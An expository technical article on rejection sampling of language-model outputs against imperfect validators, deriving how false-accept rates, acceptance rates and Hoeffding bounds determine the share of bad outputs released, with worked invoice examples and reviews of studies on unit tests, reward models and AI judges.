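# Rejection sampling with an imperfect verifier: what a validator's error rate guarantees about released outputs

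## Releasing only the outputs that pass a test

Rejection sampling is a method for getting good outputs from a source that produces both good and bad ones. A system draws an output, tests it, and releases it if it passes. Otherwise, it discards the output and draws another. John von Neumann used the method to turn random numbers with one distribution into random numbers with another. In that use the acceptance step is exact, so the accepted numbers follow the intended distribution. Developers now use the same loop with language models, but their acceptance tests are sometimes wrong, so some bad outputs are released.

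Suppose a company asks a language model to write a program that reads the date off an invoice. The company has a large archive of old invoices whose dates a clerk has already typed in. Separate software picks 100 of these invoices at random, runs the new program on each, and compares the answers with the clerk's. If at least 80 agree, the company uses the program, since the clerk can deal with the rest. If fewer agree, the software deletes the program and sends the model the same request again, without mentioning the failure.

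The language model is the *generator*. For a fixed request, it amounts to a probability distribution over all the programs it might write, and each program is one draw from that distribution. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) uses the same setup. A *candidate* is a program that the model has written but nobody has judged yet. The *validator*, which many papers call a "verifier", is the software that accepts or rejects it. A *trial* is one run on one invoice, and K is the number of trials per candidate, here 100.

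A candidate's *pass rate*, q, is the probability that it passes one trial, which in this example is the share of the whole archive that it would read correctly. Since q is unknown, the validator uses the *empirical pass rate*, the fraction of the K trials that the candidate passed, and accepts the candidate if this fraction reaches the *threshold* τ, here 0.8. *EXECTUNE* (Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definitions to strategies, which are short plans that a cheaper model follows to solve a problem. A generator writes the strategies, and a trial is one attempt by the cheaper model.

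An *unacceptable output* is one that fails the standard that matters, whether or not the validator accepts it. Suppose the company considers a program bad if its true pass rate is below 0.8. Then the test measures the right thing and errs only by chance, such as when a program with q = 0.75 happens to draw an easy hundred invoices. Real tests often miss part of what people care about. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI-written fixes for real bug reports and would have rejected many that passed the automated tests.

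### What comes out of the loop

How likely a program is to get through depends on its true pass rate. With independent trials the number of passes follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances for the invoice test:

| True pass rate q | Chance of at least 80 passes in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.00002 |
| 0.70 | 0.016 |
| 0.75 | 0.149 |
| 0.80 | 0.559 |
| 0.85 | 0.934 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 |

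Suppose the model writes only three programs: a good one with q = 0.90 on 20% of draws, a middling one with q = 0.75 on 30%, and a poor one with q = 0.60 on 50%. Out of 10,000 candidates, 2,000 are good, and nearly all of them pass. About 446 of the 3,000 middling ones pass, and most likely none of the 5,000 poor ones do. The *acceptance rate* A is the probability that a fresh candidate passes. The validator accepts about 2,444 candidates in all, so A is about 0.24. The *false-accept rate* is the probability that a bad candidate passes. The middling and poor candidates are the bad ones, and about 446 of those 8,000 pass, so the false-accept rate is about 5.6%.

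The conditional probability of X given Y is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of Y. This is the share of cases with Y in which X also holds. Given acceptance, a program is the good one with probability 1,998/2,444, or about 82%, and the middling one with probability about 18%. These percentages make up the *accepted distribution*, the generator's distribution conditioned on acceptance.

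The loop, though, releases the first candidate that passes, and it may take several draws to get there. It is not quite obvious that this first success follows the accepted distribution, but the proof is short. Write G(z) for the probability that the generator produces program z, and a(z) for the probability that the validator accepts z, as in the table. Then

A = Σ G(z) a(z), summed over all programs z.

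For z to come out on draw number i, the first i − 1 candidates must all fail, which has probability (1 − A)^(i−1), and then the generator must produce z and the validator accept it, which has probability G(z) a(z). Adding up over every possible i gives

P(the first accepted candidate is z) = G(z) a(z) × [1 + (1 − A) + (1 − A)² + …] = G(z) a(z) / A,

because the geometric series in the brackets sums to 1/A. The right-hand side is the probability of z given acceptance. The number of failures beforehand drops out: a program released after fifty rejections is no more and no less likely to be bad than one that passed on the first draw.

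The argument holds only if some candidates pass (A > 0) and every candidate is drawn independently from the same distribution. Lingam and colleagues' system doesn't meet the second condition, because its generator revises a failed strategy using feedback on the failure, so the second candidate depends on the first. The argument also assumes that the loop can run until a candidate passes. A real system usually stops after some number of attempts and returns nothing if none has passed, which is called *abstention*.

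### Acceptance sampling in industry

Manufacturers faced the same problem a century ago. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to work out for the Bell telephone company how a buyer could judge a delivery from a sample and keep out defective material at the lowest inspection cost. The US military used the method to test bullets in the Second World War. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, explains that testing every bullet would leave none to ship, while testing none would risk failures in battle. An inspector therefore draws a random sample from a batch, called a lot, and uses it to accept or reject the whole lot. According to the handbook, the purpose is to make this decision, not to estimate the lot's quality.

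A lot corresponds to a candidate, and an inspected item corresponds to a trial. Engineers describe a sampling plan by its *operating characteristic curve*, which plots the chance of acceptance against true quality. The table for the invoice program gives six points on such a curve. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the example of a plan that samples 52 items and accepts the lot if at most 3 are defective. This plan accepts a lot with probability 0.998 if 1% of its items are defective, 0.930 if 3% are, 0.502 if 7% are, and 0.115 if 12% are. The probability falls gradually, whereas a perfect test would accept every lot below some defect rate and reject every lot above it.

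The engineer chooses a plan by fixing two points on the curve. The first sets the *producer's risk*, the probability of rejecting a lot of a stated good quality. The second sets the *consumer's risk*, the probability of accepting a lot of a stated bad quality, which is the false-accept rate for lots of that quality. These two points determine the sample size and the permitted number of defects.

NIST also calculates the outgoing defect rate under this plan when inspectors check every item in each rejected lot and replace the defective ones. For lots of 10,000 items, an incoming defect rate of 3% gives an outgoing rate of 2.78%. The outgoing rate peaks at 3.72% when the incoming rate is 6%, and falls to 1.38% when the incoming rate is 12%. The outgoing rate therefore depends on the incoming rate even though the plan and its curve stay the same. The drop at high incoming rates comes entirely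 from the full inspection of rejected lots. The sampling loop has no such step. It replaces a rejected candidate with another draw from the same generator, and that draw may be just as bad.

### Hoeffding's inequality

The binomial table requires a separate calculation for every q and every K. For a guarantee it is handier to have one formula that limits how often luck can carry a weak candidate over the threshold. Wassily Hoeffding published one in 1963. For K independent trials, each scored 0 or 1, and any η > 0,

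P(empirical mean − true mean ≥ η) ≤ exp(−2Kη²).

MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general version, for sums of independent quantities that each stay within fixed limits. Setting the limits to 0 and 1 and dividing the sum by K yields the bound above. This one-sided form covers only results that overstate the candidate's quality, which are the ones that cause false accepts.

Applying the inequality requires a *margin* η below the threshold τ. A *low-pass-rate candidate* is one with q at most τ − η, and B is the set of all such candidates. With τ = 0.8 and η = 0.2, B contains the programs that read at most 60% of the archive correctly. Such a program can pass only if its empirical pass rate exceeds its true pass rate by at least 0.2. For K = 100, the inequality bounds the probability of this by exp(−8), about 0.0003. The exact probability for q = 0.60, given in the table, is about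 twenty times smaller, but the bound applies to each program in B and doesn't require knowing its pass rate. Lingam and colleagues base their guarantee for accepted strategies on this step.

To prove the bound, let D be the number of passes minus its expected value. For any λ > 0, D ≥ Kη exactly when exp(λD) ≥ exp(λKη). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches c > 0 with probability at most its mean divided by c, so the probability that D ≥ Kη is at most exp(−λKη) times the mean of exp(λD). The proof then uses the independence of the trials to write that mean as a product of K factors, one per trial. For scores between 0 and 1, each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), by a lemma also due to Hoeffding. The resulting bound is exp(−λKη + Kλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4η, where it equals exp(−2Kη²).

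Without independence, the mean does not split into a product and the bound fails. If all hundred invoices came from one supplier and had the same layout, a program that suited that layout would pass every trial, and the hundred results would provide little more information than one. The trials can vary in difficulty, though, as long as "true mean" refers to the average of their success probabilities.

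### Where the loop runs now

Code is the most natural case because a computer can run it. ByteDance describes a system in which several language models propose fixes for a reported bug, and a testing agent discards those that break the project's existing tests. Such tests are usually incomplete, so some faulty programs pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studies validators that never reject a correct program but accept some faulty ones, and concludes that these false accepts limit accuracy however many samples are drawn. Models increasingly write the tests as well, and the errors can then be mostly false rejections. In one set of runs in *VerifierBench* (2026), between 68 and 75 of 222 model-written validators rejected every output they checked, including good ones, so filtering with any of them would have released nothing.

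Answers in ordinary language are harder to check by rule. For example, a simple comparison treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025, *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*). Developers therefore often use a language model as the judge. These judges tend to lean towards accepting answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which cites one with 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (right answers rejected) on a set of mathematics problems. But a scoring model called AceMath-7B-RM leaned the other way in another test, where the wrong answers were artificial corruptions. It accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones.

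The loop also selects training data. Lingam and colleagues keep a coding strategy if the program written from it passes its unit tests, then train a small model to imitate the strategies they kept. The next model learns from any false accept, so *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calculates the probability that a training sample is wrong given that it passed. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) apply acceptance sampling, the factory method, to batches of hand-made labels. They find that it needs up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate with the same statistical guarantees.

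A validator's false-accept rate is easily confused with the *bad share*, the fraction of accepted outputs that are bad. The false-accept rate is the fraction of all bad outputs that the validator accepts. In the invoice example, the false-accept rate is 5.6% and the bad share is 18%. For *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a trained mathematical reader checked 101 model-written counterexamples that the validator had accepted and confirmed 99. The paper calls the remaining 2% the false-accept rate, but it is the bad share, because it is a fraction of the accepted counterexamples. Calculating the false-accept rate would require counting all the invalid counterexamples the model produced, including those the validator caught. Tests on known wrong answers measure a validator's false-accept rate, but the bad share determines how often people who use the released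 outputs get a bad one.

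## A small false-accept rate can leave many bad outputs among those accepted

Papers on rejection sampling use "false positive rate" for both the false-accept rate and the bad share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses it for the share of bad candidates that pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* mostly uses it for the share of passing candidates that are bad. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using a term from statistics, "false discovery rate", for the expected bad share. Calculating the bad share from the false-accept rate requires two more numbers.

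### The formula for the bad share

Let p be the share of the generator's outputs that are good, f the false-accept rate, and t the *true-accept rate*, which is the probability that the validator accepts a good candidate. A fresh candidate is good and passes with probability pt. It is bad and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The acceptance rate A is the sum of these, so

bad share = (1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f).

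For the invoice programs, p = 0.2, t = 0.999 and f = 0.056, which gives 18%, the same as counting programs did.

This is Bayes' theorem, and it is easier to read in terms of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An accepted output is bad with probability (1 − p)f/A and good with probability pt/A. Dividing one by the other cancels A:

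odds of bad after acceptance = (1 − p)/p × f/t.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves the equivalent statement for the odds of a correct output. The factor (1 − p)/p is the odds, before any test, that a candidate is bad. The validator only multiplies these odds by f/t. If it accepts every good candidate and 1% of the bad ones, it divides the odds of a bad output by 100, so the bad share still depends on the initial odds. The table shows this for 100,000 candidates. Its last column gives the false-accept rate needed to reduce the bad share to 1%.

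| Share of good outputs, p | Good candidates accepted | Bad candidates accepted | Odds of bad before the test | Odds of bad after | Bad share | f needed for a 1% bad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 950 | 19 | 0.19 | 16% | 0.053% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 999 | 9.99 | 91% | 0.001% |

When the generator is right half the time and the validator has a 1% false-accept rate, about 1% of the accepted outputs are bad, which may be one reason people confuse the two rates. In the bottom row, the validator rejects 98,901 of the 99,900 bad candidates, but the 999 it accepts outnumber the good ones by about ten to one. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), which concerns automated security reviews, gives an example with a rate of correct candidates between these two. If 1% of the proposed conclusions are correct and the checker accepts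 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones, only 47.6% of the accepted conclusions are correct.

Very low values of p occur even in ordinary benchmarks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves problems from the MATH competition set 27% of the time on average. But Iyengar finds 44 problems, out of the 128 in the sample, that the model almost never solves.

False rejections matter too, because t is in the denominator. A validator that rejects half of the good candidates doubles the odds that an accepted one is bad, compared with one that accepts them all at the same false-accept rate. Still, a strict validator can let through a much smaller share of bad outputs than a lenient one. The AI judge mentioned earlier, with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, has f/t = 0.40. The scoring model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of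 correct ones, has f/t = 0.033. If these rates held for a generator that is right half the time, 29% of the outputs accepted by the judge would be bad, compared with 3% of those accepted by the scoring model. The stricter validator requires more draws per accepted output.

A system can also require a candidate to pass several tests. Aksu shows that if their errors are independent, each test multiplies the odds by its own f/t. With f = 1% and t = 1 for each test, adding a second independent test would cut the bad share in the bottom row of the table from 91% to about 9%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because AI judges in particular tend to accept the same wrong answers.

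### Redrawing cannot raise accuracy past a ceiling

For a single request, p, t and f are fixed, so any output the loop releases is good with probability 1 − bad share, no matter how many rejections came before it.

Redrawing does raise the chance that the loop releases anything at all. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that draws at most N candidates, counting abstention as a failure:

P(the system releases a good output) = (pt/A) × [1 − (1 − A)^N].

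The bracketed term is the probability that at least one of the N candidates passes, and pt/A is the ceiling, equal to 1 − bad share. Iyengar's version picks at random among the accepted candidates instead of taking the first, but the result is the same because the order of independent draws doesn't matter.

With p = 5%, t = 1 and f = 1%, the probability of releasing a good output cannot exceed 84.0%. It is 5% with one draw, 39% with ten and 83.9% with a hundred, so further draws add almost nothing. A hundred draws include at least one good output 99.4% of the time, but in about 15.5% of runs the verifier accepts a bad output before reaching a good one.

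In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived the same ceiling and checked it on a few questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They drew and scored 1,000 answers to each question, estimated the validator's error rates, and predicted the accuracy of rejection sampling at different thresholds. The predictions closely matched simulated rejection sampling, but both used the same 1,000 answers, so the match mainly confirms the algebra.

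The ceiling on accuracy applies to a fixed threshold, and a stricter threshold can raise it by lowering f/t. But Dorner and colleagues show that if f/t levels off above zero as the threshold rises, the ceiling stays below 100% even with unlimited draws. They prove that the same limit applies to *best-of-N* sampling, which draws N candidates and releases the one with the highest score. They also prove that accuracy with few draws is a poor guide to the ceiling, because two validators that perform equally well at first can differ widely as the number of draws grows.

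### Weak and strong models under the same tests

Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan measured this ceiling for language models of different strengths. They posted the work as *Inference Scaling FLaws* in November 2024 and presented it as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises with unit tests. Other researchers later wrote much more thorough tests for the same exercises, called HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The original tests served as the validator, and the extended tests determined whether an accepted program was correct. On HumanEval they collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model, and 1,000 from Cohere's Command Light, which often failed to produce any passing program. On MBPP they collected 50. They left out exercises on which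 some program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, so the validator never rejects a correct program and t = 1.

One HumanEval exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program generated by the model CodeGen-6B did this but also converted every number to an integer. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers. It failed the extended tests, which included decimals.

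On both benchmarks, weaker models had a larger share of incorrect programs among those accepted, and the relationship was close to linear. Exercises with poor tests accounted for most of this trend. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of the 321 MBPP exercises, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct, and the trend was stronger on those exercises.

Stroebl and colleagues then compared each model's ceiling with the accuracy of a single, unfiltered program from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the strongest model in the experiment. Several models had ceilings below that accuracy, so they cannot match one draw from GPT-4o by resampling against these tests, however large their budget. The ceilings are somewhat uncertain because a model sometimes produced no passing program for an exercise, which leaves its bad share there unknown. Stroebl and colleagues therefore report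 bounds that count those exercises as all correct or all wrong.

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are far stronger. The experiment is useful for the relationship it found between accuracy and bad share, but it doesn't show which current models can replace others.

These ceilings are averages over exercises, which can differ a lot from the result of applying the formula once to the whole benchmark. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval with a simple model in which 58% of the exercises are easy and 42% are hard. The generator solves easy exercises on 87% of draws and hard ones on 13%. The tests accept 25% of wrong programs in both groups. The formula gives a bad share of 3.6% on an easy exercise and 63% on a hard one, so if a loop releases one program per exercise, about 28% of the released programs are bad. Pooling all the draws first gives p = 56%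 and a bad share of 16%. This pooled figure is too low because easy exercises supply most of the accepted programs in the pool, whereas the loop releases one program for each exercise.

### Stronger models' errors pass more often

Iyengar reanalysed the samples released by Stroebl and colleagues and found that the tests accept a larger fraction of stronger models' wrong programs than of weaker models'. This counts against Stroebl and colleagues' suggestion that the result arises because weaker models tend to write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. On HumanEval, the original tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model from 2023, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rankings by accuracy and false-accept rate are almost the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation is 0.95 for ten models on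 MBPP. Three models on CodeContests, a set of harder competition problems, also fall in the same order.

Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier finding, but the two papers measured different quantities. As models get stronger, the share of bad outputs falls and the false-accept rate rises.

A stronger model can have a higher false-accept rate and still a smaller share of bad programs among those accepted, because it writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right on 20% of draws and has f = 1.5%, while a strong one is right on 87% and has f = 31%, with t = 1 for both. For the weak model, the odds of a bad program are 4 before the test and 4 × 0.015 = 0.06 after it, which gives a bad share of 5.7%. For the strong model, the odds are 0.149 before and 0.149 × 0.31 = 0.046 after, which gives a bad share of 4.4%. The strong model's false-accept rate is about 21 times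 as high, but its odds of writing a bad program are about 27 times lower, so its bad share is slightly lower.

The values of p here are only illustrative, and using one p for a whole benchmark obscures how rarely the model solves the hard exercises. In this calculation, 94% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 87% of single draws from the strong model. The real weak models that fell short of GPT-4o did so partly because they hardly ever solve some exercises, and a large share of the programs that pass on those exercises are wrong.

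The strong model's advantage is also not guaranteed. If f were 45% instead of 31%, its bad share would be 6.3%, larger than the weak model's. *Mining or Synthesis?* concludes that less capable generators always carry a higher risk of wrong samples among those accepted, but its derivation varies only the generator's ability and holds the validator's error rate constant. In Iyengar's figures, the error rate varies too.

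The invoice programs show how f can rise without any change to the test. With the original generator, f was only 5.6% because most bad programs were poor ones, which almost never pass, whereas about 15% of middling ones do. Suppose the company switches to a better model that writes no poor programs, only 40% good and 60% middling. Every bad program is now middling, so f rises to about 15%. Judged by f alone, the test would seem nearly three times worse. But the bad share of accepted programs stays at 18%, because almost no poor programs passed before.

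AI judges show the same pattern. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to maths, knowledge and reasoning questions. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by the weak model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false-accept rate rose from 32% to 83%. Because strong models may fail on different questions, where errors are harder to spot, Zhou and colleagues compared rejection rates only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. They attribute the difference to weak models contradicting themselves or making other visible slips, while strong models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

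In that study, filtering brought some weak generators close to stronger ones. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B beat the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points before filtering and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered the answers. The smaller model's errors were easier to catch, which made up for most of its lower accuracy.

### Resetting the threshold for each generator

Some validators, such as *reward models*, rate each answer with a number, and the developer decides how high a score an answer needs to pass. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With the same threshold for both generators, 16 of the 19 reward models passed the stronger generator's wrong answers at a higher rate than the weaker one's.

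Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Now the stronger generator's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would produce. This suggests that reward models give the stronger generator's answers higher scores whether they are right or wrong. A fixed threshold would then pass more of its wrong answers, and adjusting the threshold for each generator would remove the difference.

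This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two generators from one family, and it counts how many reward models favoured each side without showing by how much. Resetting the threshold also requires a set of answers from each generator that the developer already knows to be correct, and it works only for validators that produce a score. A fixed set of unit tests that a program either passes or fails has no threshold to adjust, and neither does a judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect".

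A false-accept rate therefore depends on both the generator and the validator. Dorner and colleagues define both error rates as probabilities over a particular generator's outputs. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) also gives each error its own probability of passing, and the false-accept rate is the average of these probabilities over the errors the generator actually makes. A validator that catches nearly all random errors can still miss the ones its generator makes most often, so the paper requires the rate to be measured on the generator's own errors, not on synthetic errors or another model's.

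By that standard, we cannot use AceMath-7B-RM's 2.0% false-accept rate in the formula for a real generator, because the wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions. The same problem arises when a company upgrades its model but keeps using the old error rate. Iyengar advises measuring the validator again whenever the generator changes, and the HumanEval figures suggest that this matters even when the new generator is better.

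## The bound from a finite number of trials

The validator accepts a low-pass-rate candidate with probability at most exp(−2Kη²), whichever generator wrote it. A developer therefore doesn't have to remeasure the false-accept rate for this kind of bad output when the generator changes. Lingam and colleagues use this per-candidate limit to bound what the loop releases.

### The theorem and its proof

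Write δ for exp(−2Kη²), and recall that B is the set of candidates with q ≤ τ − η. If the K trials are independent and A > 0, then

P(an accepted candidate is in B) ≤ δ/A.

The proof starts from the fact that a candidate in B can pass only if its empirical pass rate exceeds its true one by η or more. By Hoeffding's inequality,

a(z) ≤ δ for every z in B.

The accepted distribution gives z the probability G(z) a(z)/A. Adding these up over B gives

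P(an accepted candidate is in B) = Σ G(z) a(z) / A, summed over z in B.

Replacing each a(z) with δ can only increase the sum, so

P(an accepted candidate is in B) ≤ (δ/A) × Σ G(z) = G(B) δ/A,

where G(B) is the probability that a fresh candidate is in B. Since G(B) is at most 1, this is at most δ/A.

The result is the formula for the bad share, (1 − p)f/A, with "bad" narrowed to mean "in B". G(B) replaces 1 − p, and the upper limit δ replaces f.

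The last line of the proof replaces G(B)δ/A with δ/A, which can be far larger. Suppose 2% of a generator's candidates are in B, and half of all candidates pass. With K = 20 and η = 0.2, δ/A is 40%, but G(B)δ/A is 0.8%. Lingam and colleagues state only the weaker form, which requires no knowledge of G(B). A developer who has an upper limit on G(B) can use the sharper form, but that limit has to come from measurements on the generator and is no longer valid when the generator changes. The sharper form helps least when very few candidates pass, which is also when the bound is weakest, because this usually happens when most candidates are in B, and G(B) is then close to 1.

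For the invoice programs, with K = 100, τ = 0.8 and η = 0.2, only the poor programs (q = 0.60) are in B. The generator writes them half the time, and A is 0.244. Their share of the accepted programs is at most 0.14% by the theorem and at most 0.07% by the sharper form. The actual share is about 0.003%.

### A floor under the average pass rate

Lingam and colleagues also derive a bound on how well accepted candidates perform on average:

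average q among accepted candidates ≥ (τ − η)(1 − δ/A).

Accepted candidates outside B have pass rates above τ − η, and those in B have pass rates of at least zero. The average pass rate of accepted candidates is therefore at least (τ − η) times the share of them outside B, and that share is at least 1 − δ/A.

The paper states this for any η > 0, but it is true only for η ≤ τ. The last step multiplies an inequality by τ − η, which reverses the inequality if τ − η is negative. Suppose every candidate passes 1% of the time, the validator runs one trial, and τ = 0.5, so that A = 0.01. With η = 1, the formula would give an average pass rate of at least 6.3, but a pass rate cannot exceed 1. The restriction doesn't matter in practice, because B is empty when η > τ.

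This floor is often low. For the invoice programs, the best choice of margin is about 0.16, which gives a floor of 0.62. The accepted programs actually average 0.87. Even the generator's unfiltered programs average 0.705, so the formula alone doesn't show that filtering helped here.

### Why there is no union bound over candidates

People who know statistical learning theory may expect a further penalty for the number of candidates tested. If a developer tests a thousand weak candidates, a few may pass by luck, and the loop releases exactly those that pass. The standard remedy is a *union bound*, which adds up the candidates' failure probabilities so that the guarantee covers all of them at once.

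*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives the example of a rule that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 days. If the forecaster chose the rule before seeing those days, its true error rate is between 0.30 and 0.47 with 90% confidence. If the forecaster chose it after comparing several rules on the same days, the interval must be wider, because the chosen rule may only have been the luckiest. Giving this rule a tenth of the permitted 10% failure probability, and the other rules the rest, widens the interval to between 0.26 and 0.51.

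*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) uses a union bound for the same reason. Its algorithm computes several candidate plans for controlling a machine, certifies some of them as safe enough, and returns the certified plan with the lowest estimated cost. Because the algorithm chooses a plan after the tests, the certificate has to hold for whichever one it picks.

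The sampling loop tests each candidate against a fixed threshold on its own trials, without comparing it to other candidates. The theorem concerns the share of bad candidates among those that pass, which is an average over the generator's draws. If a(z) is at most δ for every program z in B, its average over B is also at most δ, however many programs B contains.

Each additional draw is another chance to release an output in B, and dividing by A already accounts for this. The loop reaches draw number i with probability (1 − A)^(i−1), and the chance that this draw is in B and passes is at most δ. Summing over all i gives the bound δ/A, which is the maximum risk per draw, δ, times the average number of draws until one passes, 1/A.

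*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) considers an AI agent that proposes changes to itself and adopts any change that raises its benchmark score by enough. The paper proves that if none of the changes has any real benefit, one of them will almost certainly pass a fixed threshold once the agent has tried enough of them. The equivalent extreme case in the sampling loop is a generator whose candidates are all in B, so the first one to pass is certainly bad. The theorem is consistent with this because every candidate passes with probability at most δ, so A is at most δ and the bound δ/A is at least 1.

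A developer who wants the stronger guarantee that none of the released outputs is in B has to add up the risks of the individual outputs. With K = 100, η = 0.2 and A = 0.05, the theorem limits the expected share in B to 0.67%, which still allows an average of up to 67 among 10,000 released outputs.

### How many trials are enough

The table gives δ/A for a margin of 0.2. It treats A as fixed, although in practice A may change somewhat with K.

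| Trials, K | A = 0.5 | A = 0.05 | A = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 404% (no information) | 20,190% (no information) |
| 50 | 3.7% | 37% | 1,832% (no information) |
| 100 | 0.067% | 0.67% | 34% |
| 200 | 0.00002% | 0.0002% | 0.011% |

A share can't exceed 100%, so the bounds in the three marked cells are uninformative. With 50 trials, the bound is useful if half of the candidates pass, but not if only one in a thousand does.

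Setting δ/A equal to a target share b and solving for K gives

K = ln(1/(Ab)) / (2η²).

To limit the share in B to 1% with a margin of 0.2, the validator needs 67 trials if A = 0.5, 96 if A = 0.05 and 144 if A = 0.001. A 500-fold drop in the acceptance rate only about doubles the number of trials per candidate, because A appears inside a logarithm. The margin has a much larger effect. Halving it to 0.1 about quadruples the number of trials, from 96 to 381 if A = 0.05.

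The validator uses only K and τ, not the margin η. The theorem holds for every η, so a single test gives a bound for each margin. With K = 100, τ = 0.8 and A = 0.05, at most 0.67% of accepted candidates have pass rates of 0.6 or less, and at most 22% have pass rates of 0.65 or less. For pass rates of 0.7 or less, the formula gives 271%, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 100%.

A is the acceptance rate for one request, and averaging it over many requests can make the computed bound much too low. Suppose a developer collects one accepted output for each of many problems, and A is 0.5 on half of the problems and 0.001 on the other half. With 100 trials and a margin of 0.2, the bounds for the two groups are 0.067% and 34%, so the bound for the whole collection is about 17%. Using the average acceptance rate, 0.25, would give 0.13%. This is the same pooling error as in the HumanEval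 example.

### Hoeffding's bound against the exact probability

For pass-or-fail trials of equal difficulty, the developer can replace δ with an exact probability. The chance of passing rises with q, so the candidates in B with the best chance are those with q = τ − η. The binomial distribution gives that chance exactly, and the rest of the proof stays the same. For 50 trials, with τ = 0.8 and η = 0.2, the two versions compare as follows:

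| Method | Chance that a candidate with q = 0.6 passes | A = 0.5 | A = 0.05 | A = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.0183 | 3.7% | 37% | no information |
| Exact binomial | 0.0022 | 0.44% | 4.4% | no information |

The exact calculation lowers the bound by a factor of about eight. This makes the middle cell useful, but the last cell is still too high to be useful, at 220%. With 100 trials, the bound for A = 0.001 falls from 34% to 1.6%.

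Langford derives the simple formula from the exact probability in two steps, and each one loosens it. Markov's inequality leads first to the Chernoff bound, exp(−K × D), where D is the relative entropy between the threshold and the true pass rate:

D = τ ln(τ/q) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − q)).

For τ = 0.8 and q = 0.6, D is 0.0915, and the Chernoff bound for 50 trials is 0.0103. D is always at least 2(τ − q)², and replacing D with this lower bound gives Hoeffding's bound of 0.0183. In this example, most of the looseness comes from Markov's inequality.

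The gap widens when pass rates are close to 0 or 1. For a given number of trials, Hoeffding's bound depends only on the difference between τ and q, but results vary less from sample to sample when a candidate nearly always passes or nearly always fails. If the validator requires all 50 trials to pass, a candidate with q = 0.8 is accepted with probability 0.8⁵⁰, about 0.000014, while Hoeffding's bound is again 0.0183. Under the 52-item inspection plan from NIST's handbook, a lot with 12% defective items is accepted with probability 0.115, but Hoeffding's bound is 0.67.

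Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, met this difficulty when they designed a test of whether an AI system understands a subject. One requirement is that the system gives ridiculous answers at a rate of at most 0.00052. If it gives none during the test, the Chernoff bound establishes this with 95% confidence after fewer than 10,000 questions. Hoeffding's inequality requires over ten million by their calculation, but their formula omits the 2 in exp(−2Kη²). Including it reduces the number to about 5.5 million, which is still roughly a thousand times as many as the Chernoff bound requires.

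According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved Hoeffding's results until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added factors missing from two of the theorems. A developer with pass-or-fail trials doesn't need these refinements, because a computer can add up the binomial probabilities directly. Hoeffding's formula is still useful for seeing how K and η trade off. It also covers trials that give a graded score between 0 and 1, to which the binomial distribution doesn't apply.

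### Candidates just below the threshold, and good candidates that fail

The theorem doesn't limit the share of candidates with pass rates between τ − η and τ. In the invoice example, the middling programs (q = 0.75) fall in this gap, so the 0.14% bound doesn't cover them, although they make up 18% of accepted programs. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would bring them into B, but δ would then be 0.61, and dividing by A would give a useless bound of about 250%.

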